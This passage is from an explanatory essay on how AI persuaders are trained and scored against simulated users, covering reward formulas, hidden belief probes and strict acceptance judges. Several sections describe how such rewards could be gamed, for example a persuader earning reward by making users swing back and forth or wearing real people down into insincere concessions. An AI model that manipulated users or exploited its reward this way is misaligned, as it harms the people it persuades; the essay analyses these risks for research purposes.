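These records give fairly good support to the argument that people are unlikely to concede to a chatbot just to get away, since they can insult it or leave without a word instead. Most of the chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues searched had no farewell. Half of the conversations in Foote and colleagues' experiment ended after three messages or fewer from each side, and some participants insulted the chatbot or told it that it was condescending.

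Closing the window to escape an argument with a chatbot can be inconvenient. A user may be halfway through a letter to the gas supplier when the assistant starts to argue about the heating. Leaving would mean finding the letter again and explaining the problem from the beginning, so the user may type "fine, you're right, now can you finish the letter?" This concession ends the argument but not the conversation, so it can't be detected by counting farewells.

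Exit concessions could also make up a large share of all concessions even if few conversations contain one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users who argue with an assistant, 900 leave without conceding, 60 change their minds and say so, and 40 concede only to end the argument. Only 4% of the users have made an exit concession, but these account for 40% of all concessions. Silent departures show that most people don't need to concede in order to leave, but we can't tell from them whether the people who do concede are sincere.

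## Training and testing persuaders on simulated users

Training a persuader takes thousands of conversations, and few real users would answer a questionnaire after every message. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the user. A simulated user has no outside reason to end the conversation, and a program can check its stated view at any point with questions hidden from the persuader. This makes it easy to compare rewarding the persuader for concessions with rewarding it for changed views, but the comparison is only useful if simulated users behave enough like people.

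### Asking the simulated user in private

In this kind of training, the persuader writes a message, the simulated user replies, and a program scores the result, with the score used as the reward.

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, based the number on something close to a private rating. They trained small language models to argue for claims drawn from ChangeMyView, against a simulated user that started out opposed. After each reply, a separate prompt asked the simulated user to rate the claim on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The answer did not appear in the conversation. Because language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, the researchers asked about both and combined the answers:

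$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\neg Q)}{8}$$

Here $s(Q)$ is the rating of the claim, from 0 to 4, and $s(\neg Q)$ is the rating of its opposite. If a simulated user partly agrees (3) that switching the heating off overnight saves gas and is neutral (2) about the opposite, its score is 0.625.

The main reward for a message is the change in $S$ as a share of the change that was still possible. Raising the score from 0.25 to 0.5 covers a third of the remaining distance and earns 0.33, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.875 covers half and earns 0.5. If the score falls, the penalty is the share of the score that was lost. Small deductions discourage long or repetitive messages. If the simulated user writes "fair point" but its rating stays the same, the persuader earns nothing.

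Because of this scaling, if the simulated user moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and back again, the persuader gains 0.5 for the rise and loses only 0.33 for the fall, so its total reward is positive even though the user ends up where they started. Han and colleagues trained the persuader on each message separately, which gives it no incentive to plan such a swing. A developer who added up the same rewards over a whole conversation could end up rewarding the persuader for making users go back and forth.

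ToMAP also gives the persuader a list of likely objections and a prediction of how firmly the simulated user holds each one. With this help, one persuader raised agreement, scored from private ratings, by an average of 17.5 points over three turns, compared with 14.6 for a version trained without the help and 11.8 for the untrained model. In ten-turn conversations, the version without the help, which had become more repetitive during training, stopped gaining after about three turns and then slipped back, whereas ToMAP kept gaining and finished 10.6 points ahead of it.

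Han and colleagues also had people read 100 of the conversations and guess the simulated user's final rating from the dialogue alone. The guesses matched the rating 78% of the time. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the simulated user's ratings make sense to humans. But readers still misjudged about one conversation in five, even though the simulated user couldn't end the conversation early by agreeing. Some of the mistakes may have been small, such as reading "partly agree" as "agree". They also chose equal numbers of conversations for each rating, so the error rate could be different in an ordinary sample.

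### Rewards for endings and for hidden answers

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, which Minqian Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, combines a reward for how the conversation ends with a reward for changes along the way. In its scenarios, one person asks another to do something. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer wants Dr Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped develop. The simulated Webb distrusts the trials behind the new protocol and resents any hint of administrative motives. He has never disclosed two complications caused by his own protocol. The persuader knows none of this and has to find out what it can by asking.

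The simulated user ends the conversation in one of four ways.

| Ending | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Every important concern is resolved, and the user commits now | +3 |
| Conditional acceptance | The user will commit once one outside item, such as a written quote, checks out | +1 |
| Undecided | The user is still weighing the proposal, wants time to think, or has ended a stalled conversation | −1 |
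| Rejection | The user turns the proposal down | −3 |

Another model reads the transcript and adds or subtracts up to two points for the persuader's strategy.

The other part of the reward comes from questions that the persuader never sees. After each reply, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and uses it to ask the simulated user three yes-or-no questions. Has the persuader understood its worries? Is the persuader persuasive? Is the user more open to the proposal than before? The program reads the probability that the model gives to each answer, then deletes the copy. If "yes" has a probability of 90% and "no" has 10%, the score for that question is 0.8. The average of the three scores, $B_t$, can run from −1 to +1, and the reward for a turn is half the change in it:

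$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \frac{B_T - B_0}{2}$$

The sum depends only on the first and last values because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. In one example, a laboratory manager tries to get a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing. The first two turns earn almost nothing. A concrete 30-day plan then earns 0.72, handing the decision back to the scientist earns 0.24, and the final turn earns 0.03. The total is 1, the maximum, because $B$ has risen from −1 to +1.

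The training program runs each scenario four times and reinforces what the better attempts did. If all four attempts get the same final reward, the persuader learns nothing from them. This happened in 21% of cases when the researchers rewarded only endings and strategy. The hidden answers help in these cases because they let the program distinguish an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

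Liu and colleagues tested four versions of the reward on 120 new scenarios.

| Reward | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Undecided | Rejection | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending, strategy and hidden answers | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 5.7 |
| Ending and strategy | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% | 7.1 |
| Ending only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% | 7.7 |
| Hidden answers only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% | 7.0 |

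Adding the hidden answers mostly replaced undecided endings with acceptances, although rejections rose too. The conversations became shorter, so the persuader wasn't gaining acceptances by prolonging them.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers used the same 120 scenarios to pick the best saved version of the "ending and strategy" persuader. Its acceptance rate had been 21.7% only 20 training steps earlier, so a 17-point difference between two training runs could be partly due to when the researchers stopped training.

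### Open to the idea but not agreeing

A persuader can make a simulated user more receptive without getting it to agree. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the hidden answers, the best resulting persuader left the simulated user just as favourable at the end ($B$ averaged +0.67 in both cases), but full acceptance fell from 52.5% to 30%. Acceptance and better hidden answers seemed to come from different messages. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was most strongly associated with acceptance but did worst on the hidden answers. Open questions about the user's worries did best on the hidden answers but had no clear link with acceptance.

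Many simulated users seemed willing but never said so, which is the reverse of an empty concession. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the laboratory manager, the scientist's hidden answers reached their maximum by the sixth turn, but the conversation went on for four more turns and ended without a decision.

However, the hidden answers are not quite beliefs, because none of the three questions is about whether the proposal is a good idea. The user in the heating conversation could feel understood, find the assistant persuasive and be more open than before, yet still think stone walls are a special case. None of the questions is about whether the user feels pressured, either. The researchers' formula allows for such a question, with rising pressure lowering the reward, but they didn't test one.

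A simulated user's words are also an imperfect guide to what happens inside the model. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model opposite opinions and had them discuss a decision for ten rounds. They trained a simple classifier to detect agreement from the models' internal activity. When a model changed its position, it stated its agreement before its internal activity had fully shifted. The internal measure varied so much within single conversations that it would be a poor way to check any one concession. A pattern of activity that accompanies agreement also isn't necessarily a belief.

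As in the heating model, extra rounds alone could increase agreement. Across many conversations, the share of pairs in agreement roughly followed a rule in which a disagreeing pair has a fixed chance $b$ of coming to agree in each round, and an agreeing pair has a fixed chance $a$ of falling out again. If every pair starts in disagreement, the share in agreement after $t$ rounds is

$$p(t) = \frac{b}{a+b}\left[1 - (1-a-b)^t\right]$$

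If $b$ is 10% and $a$ is 2% (both invented values), 27% of pairs agree after three rounds and 60% after ten. The rule's predictions were off by about seven percentage points on average.

### Simulated users who don't get worn down

The simulated users in Liu and colleagues' scenarios work through a list of checks before each reply, starting with whether the persuader's last two or more turns have brought any new information, evidence or concession. If those turns contained only repetition, rewording, emotional pressure or evasion, the simulated user has to end the conversation undecided, and the persuader loses a point. It can also end the conversation undecided to allow time to think. It is instructed to stay firm and not to accept vague promises.

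Simulated users are told to leave without agreeing when they have had enough, which largely rules out concessions made to end the conversation. A real person in the sixth exchange about the heating can also leave without agreeing, but may prefer to say "I guess you're right". The experiment therefore can't show whether the same rewards would teach an assistant to wear real people down.

With real users, the reward for the ending could have that effect. The persuader would get −1 for "Let me think about it" and +3 for "OK, I'll do it", whether or not the person meant it. The hidden answers would do little to prevent this, because a developer can't read them from a real person. Even in the simulation, they add at most half a point to a conversation's reward, while an acceptance earns four points more than an undecided ending.

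Penalizing undecided endings also discourages persuaders from letting users take time to decide, even when that would be sensible. A real Dr Webb might ask for a week to reread the trials before changing how his unit treats sepsis. Some of the scenarios concern medical and financial decisions, where a persuader that leaves fewer people undecided isn't necessarily serving them better.

The stalling rule could still be useful in training. If simulated users reliably end the conversation when a persuader has run out of things to say, training won't reward persistence alone. The trained persuader asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages and offered concrete plans later. The untrained model had the same prompt, which advised beginning with questions, but it produced far fewer concrete plans.

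### A penalty for going back on a promise

Developers can also let the simulated user agree and then penalise the persuader if the agreement doesn't last. Zeng et al. tried this using the dialogues from Persuasion for Good, where around two in five of the people who agreed to donate gave nothing. The reward has three parts:

$$r = 0.4\,r_{\text{agree}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{donate}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{change}}$$

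The first part rewards agreement, the second rewards the amount donated, and the third penalises a change of mind. Suppose each is 1 or 0. A kept promise then earns 0.8, a refusal earns 0, and a broken promise earns 0.2. The penalty reduces the reward for a broken promise but still leaves it higher than the reward for an honest refusal. A broken promise would earn less than a refusal only if the penalty had a weight above 0.4.

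Another problem is that the researchers count people as having changed their minds if they agreed to give money and then didn't, but also if they gave without having agreed to. A penalty learned from that count could apply to the persuader even when someone is unexpectedly generous.

The persuader learned from estimated rewards rather than real donations. Three small models read the dialogue and estimated each part of the reward. In tests on the original data, they explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement (not statistically distinguishable from zero), 15.5% of the variation in donations and 6.3% of the variation in changes of mind. These estimates therefore give the persuader very little information about who will break a promise.

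Zeng et al. report that the penalty reduced retractions and slightly increased donations, but both results come from the same predictors, applied to 240 simulated dialogues for each version. The simulated users had no money to give or keep. A persuader trained to lower predicted retractions might well do so without making anyone's promise more reliable.

The one simulated dialogue printed in the paper also suggests that the simulated user is very easy to persuade. It starts by saying that it hasn't heard much about the charity. In its next reply it says it "couldn't agree more", and in the one after that it offers to contribute. When the persuader asks how much, the simulated user switches to the persuader's role, asking "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and explaining how many children that would feed.

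The basic idea could work better with records of what people did, such as the pledges and payments from the San Diego experiments. But the developer would have to wait a week or more for each result, which is one reason simulated users are attractive.

### What a judge counts as agreement

When nobody can ask the user in private, another model often has to judge from the transcript whether the persuasion worked. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) made this judgement stricter in *A Thousand Faces*. They created 1,000 simulated people with mistaken views on 200 topics, and gave each person a history that explains the mistake. The judge sorts each person's position into one of seven categories. The invented examples below apply the categories to the heating conversation.

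| Category | What the user might say |
|---|---|
| Strict acceptance | "I accept that switching it off saves gas." |
| Conditional acceptance | "If next month's bill is lower, I'll accept it." |
| Willing to consider | "I don't agree yet, but I'm willing to think again." |
| Continuing the discussion | "How does that work with stone walls?" |
| Needs more evidence | "I'll check the meter before I decide." |
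| Strict rejection | "I still think it uses more." |
| No decision | "I see what you mean." |

The judge's instructions count only strict acceptance as success. A bare "yes" or "okay" isn't enough, and neither is agreement on one detail. The instructions include the line "Do not infer a change from a more agreeable tone." If the person contradicted the claim earlier and never took that back, a friendly ending doesn't make the attempt a success.

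One of the simulated people, Arlene Booker, thinks the television network CNBC once published a headline that it now denies publishing. She has seen early wording disappear from official documents at her own office, so the denial doesn't convince her. After seven rounds, she agrees to tell people about the denial and to present her own theory as uncertain. She signs off with "We're good, then." The judge records a strict rejection because she still thinks the headline might have been real. A judge that read only her last message could easily have counted her as persuaded.

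The same judge would probput "fair point" under "no decision". "I guess you're right" is harder to classify, because it could be a hedge or an explicit acceptance of the whole claim. A user who typed "I accept your conclusion" just to end the conversation would count as a success. The seven categories can therefore screen out vague or partial agreement, but not an insincere concession that is worded firmly enough.

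Zhuang and colleagues tested three persuasion methods with each of three models playing the simulated people. Success ranged from 4.9% to 48.9%, compared with 64.5% to 100% on three other benchmarks. The judges for those benchmarks also had instructions not to count politeness, curiosity or partial openness as persuasion, so the gap is weak evidence that politeness explains the higher rates.

The simulated people in *A Thousand Faces* also had detailed backgrounds and instructions to test each challenge against their strongest existing reasons, while the other benchmarks gave their simulated users less reason to resist. Some of the other benchmarks' goals were easier too. The goal in one is only to get people to watch a film trailer, whereas Arlene had to give up her theory and be willing to correct it in front of others. Running the strict judge and an ordinary one on the same transcripts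 would show how much the criterion itself matters.

The choice of judge may matter even when the instructions stay the same. In the main comparison, each model both played the simulated people and judged whether they had accepted. Success rates were 25% to 49% with GPT-5 nano in both roles and 20% to 37% with DeepSeek. But in a separate test where DeepSeek judged single replies from both models, it found strict acceptance in 2.9% of GPT-5 nano's replies and 8.8% of its own. The conversations were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that GPT-5 nano's higher success rates may have come more from lenient judging than from simulated people who were easy to persuade.

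Checking repeatedly gives a lenient judge more chances to make a mistake. In these benchmarks, the judge checks the conversation after each reply and stops it at the first one it counts as a success, with a limit of seven rounds. If a judge wrongly marked 3% of replies as acceptance, and its mistakes were independent, 19% of seven-round conversations with people who never agreed would count as successes. The score would then rise with the turn limit even if the extra turns persuaded nobody.

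The simulated people were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same message twice as the same person, the two replies got the same label between 57% and 75% of the time. A success rate averaged over 1,000 people can still be fairly stable, but the label on a single conversation isn't very reliable.

Polite endings can mislead other automatic methods too. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity as it processed AI-written dialogues, then tested the classifier on human dialogues from Persuasion for Good. In one dialogue where the persuasion failed, the classifier's estimated probability that the person had been persuaded dropped sharply when they refused to donate, then rose again at the closing "Have a nice day!"

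That is only one conversation, but Jaipersaud and colleagues also found a general difference that may help explain it. The clearest signs of whether persuasion had worked came in the last turn or two of AI-written dialogues, but around the middle of human dialogues, before the small talk and goodbyes. A classifier trained on simulated users may therefore learn to rely on the final turns, where real people are being polite.

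### Whether simulated users give in too easily

A persuader's apparent success depends heavily on which model plays the user, so a developer could more than double or halve it by changing only that model. In Han, Liu and You's experiments, GPT-4o argued about ChangeMyView topics with several simulated users. It raised agreement by 24 points when Microsoft's Phi-4 played the user and by only 3 points when Meta's Llama 3.1 did. Liu and colleagues' best persuader won full acceptance from 75% of simulated users played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same 60 scenarios.

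In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) directly compared simulated users with people. Five people described themselves and then debated various topics with an AI persuader, in 50 conversations averaging three turns each. The researchers gave each description to a language model, which took the person's place and debated the same persuader. A model judge rated the persuader's effect at 4.94 out of 9 with the people and 4.77 with their simulated counterparts.

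On these figures, the simulated users were no easier to persuade than the people, but five people are far too few to establish that. The scores for matching conversations had a correlation of only about 0.45, so a persuader that did well with a person often did less well with that person's stand-in. The judge also rated transcripts, so if the people agreed out of politeness, that agreement would have counted in their scores. The two groups could therefore have similar scores but quite different numbers of empty concessions.

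In another test, the researchers replaced the poster's last message in real ChangeMyView discussions with one written by a simulated poster. With the real endings, the judge could tell a discussion that had earned a delta from one that hadn't 96% of the time. With the simulated endings, it could do so only 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The simulated posters were therefore only modestly able to match when a real person would announce a change of mind.

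Simulated users may also be unusually open about what they think. Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how fully speakers put their own feelings, doubts and motives into words, on a scale from 1 to 10. People in the Persuasion for Good dialogues averaged 4.0, while the simulated people averaged 5.0 in *A Thousand Faces* and 5.6 in one of the other benchmarks. The human dialogues were all about donating to one charity, so the subject may explain part of the gap. If the difference is real, a judge tested on simulated users is being tested on speakers who explain themselves more than real users do.

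A developer could add the missing behaviour to a simulated user by giving it a fixed private belief and a chance of saying "you're right" that rises with every turn, as in the invented heating figures. Training one persuader on the simulated user's stated agreement and another on its private belief would show whether the first learns to keep pressing while the second learns to stop. This would test the reward without tiring real people, but the developer would still need experiments with people to set how quickly the chance of agreeing rises.
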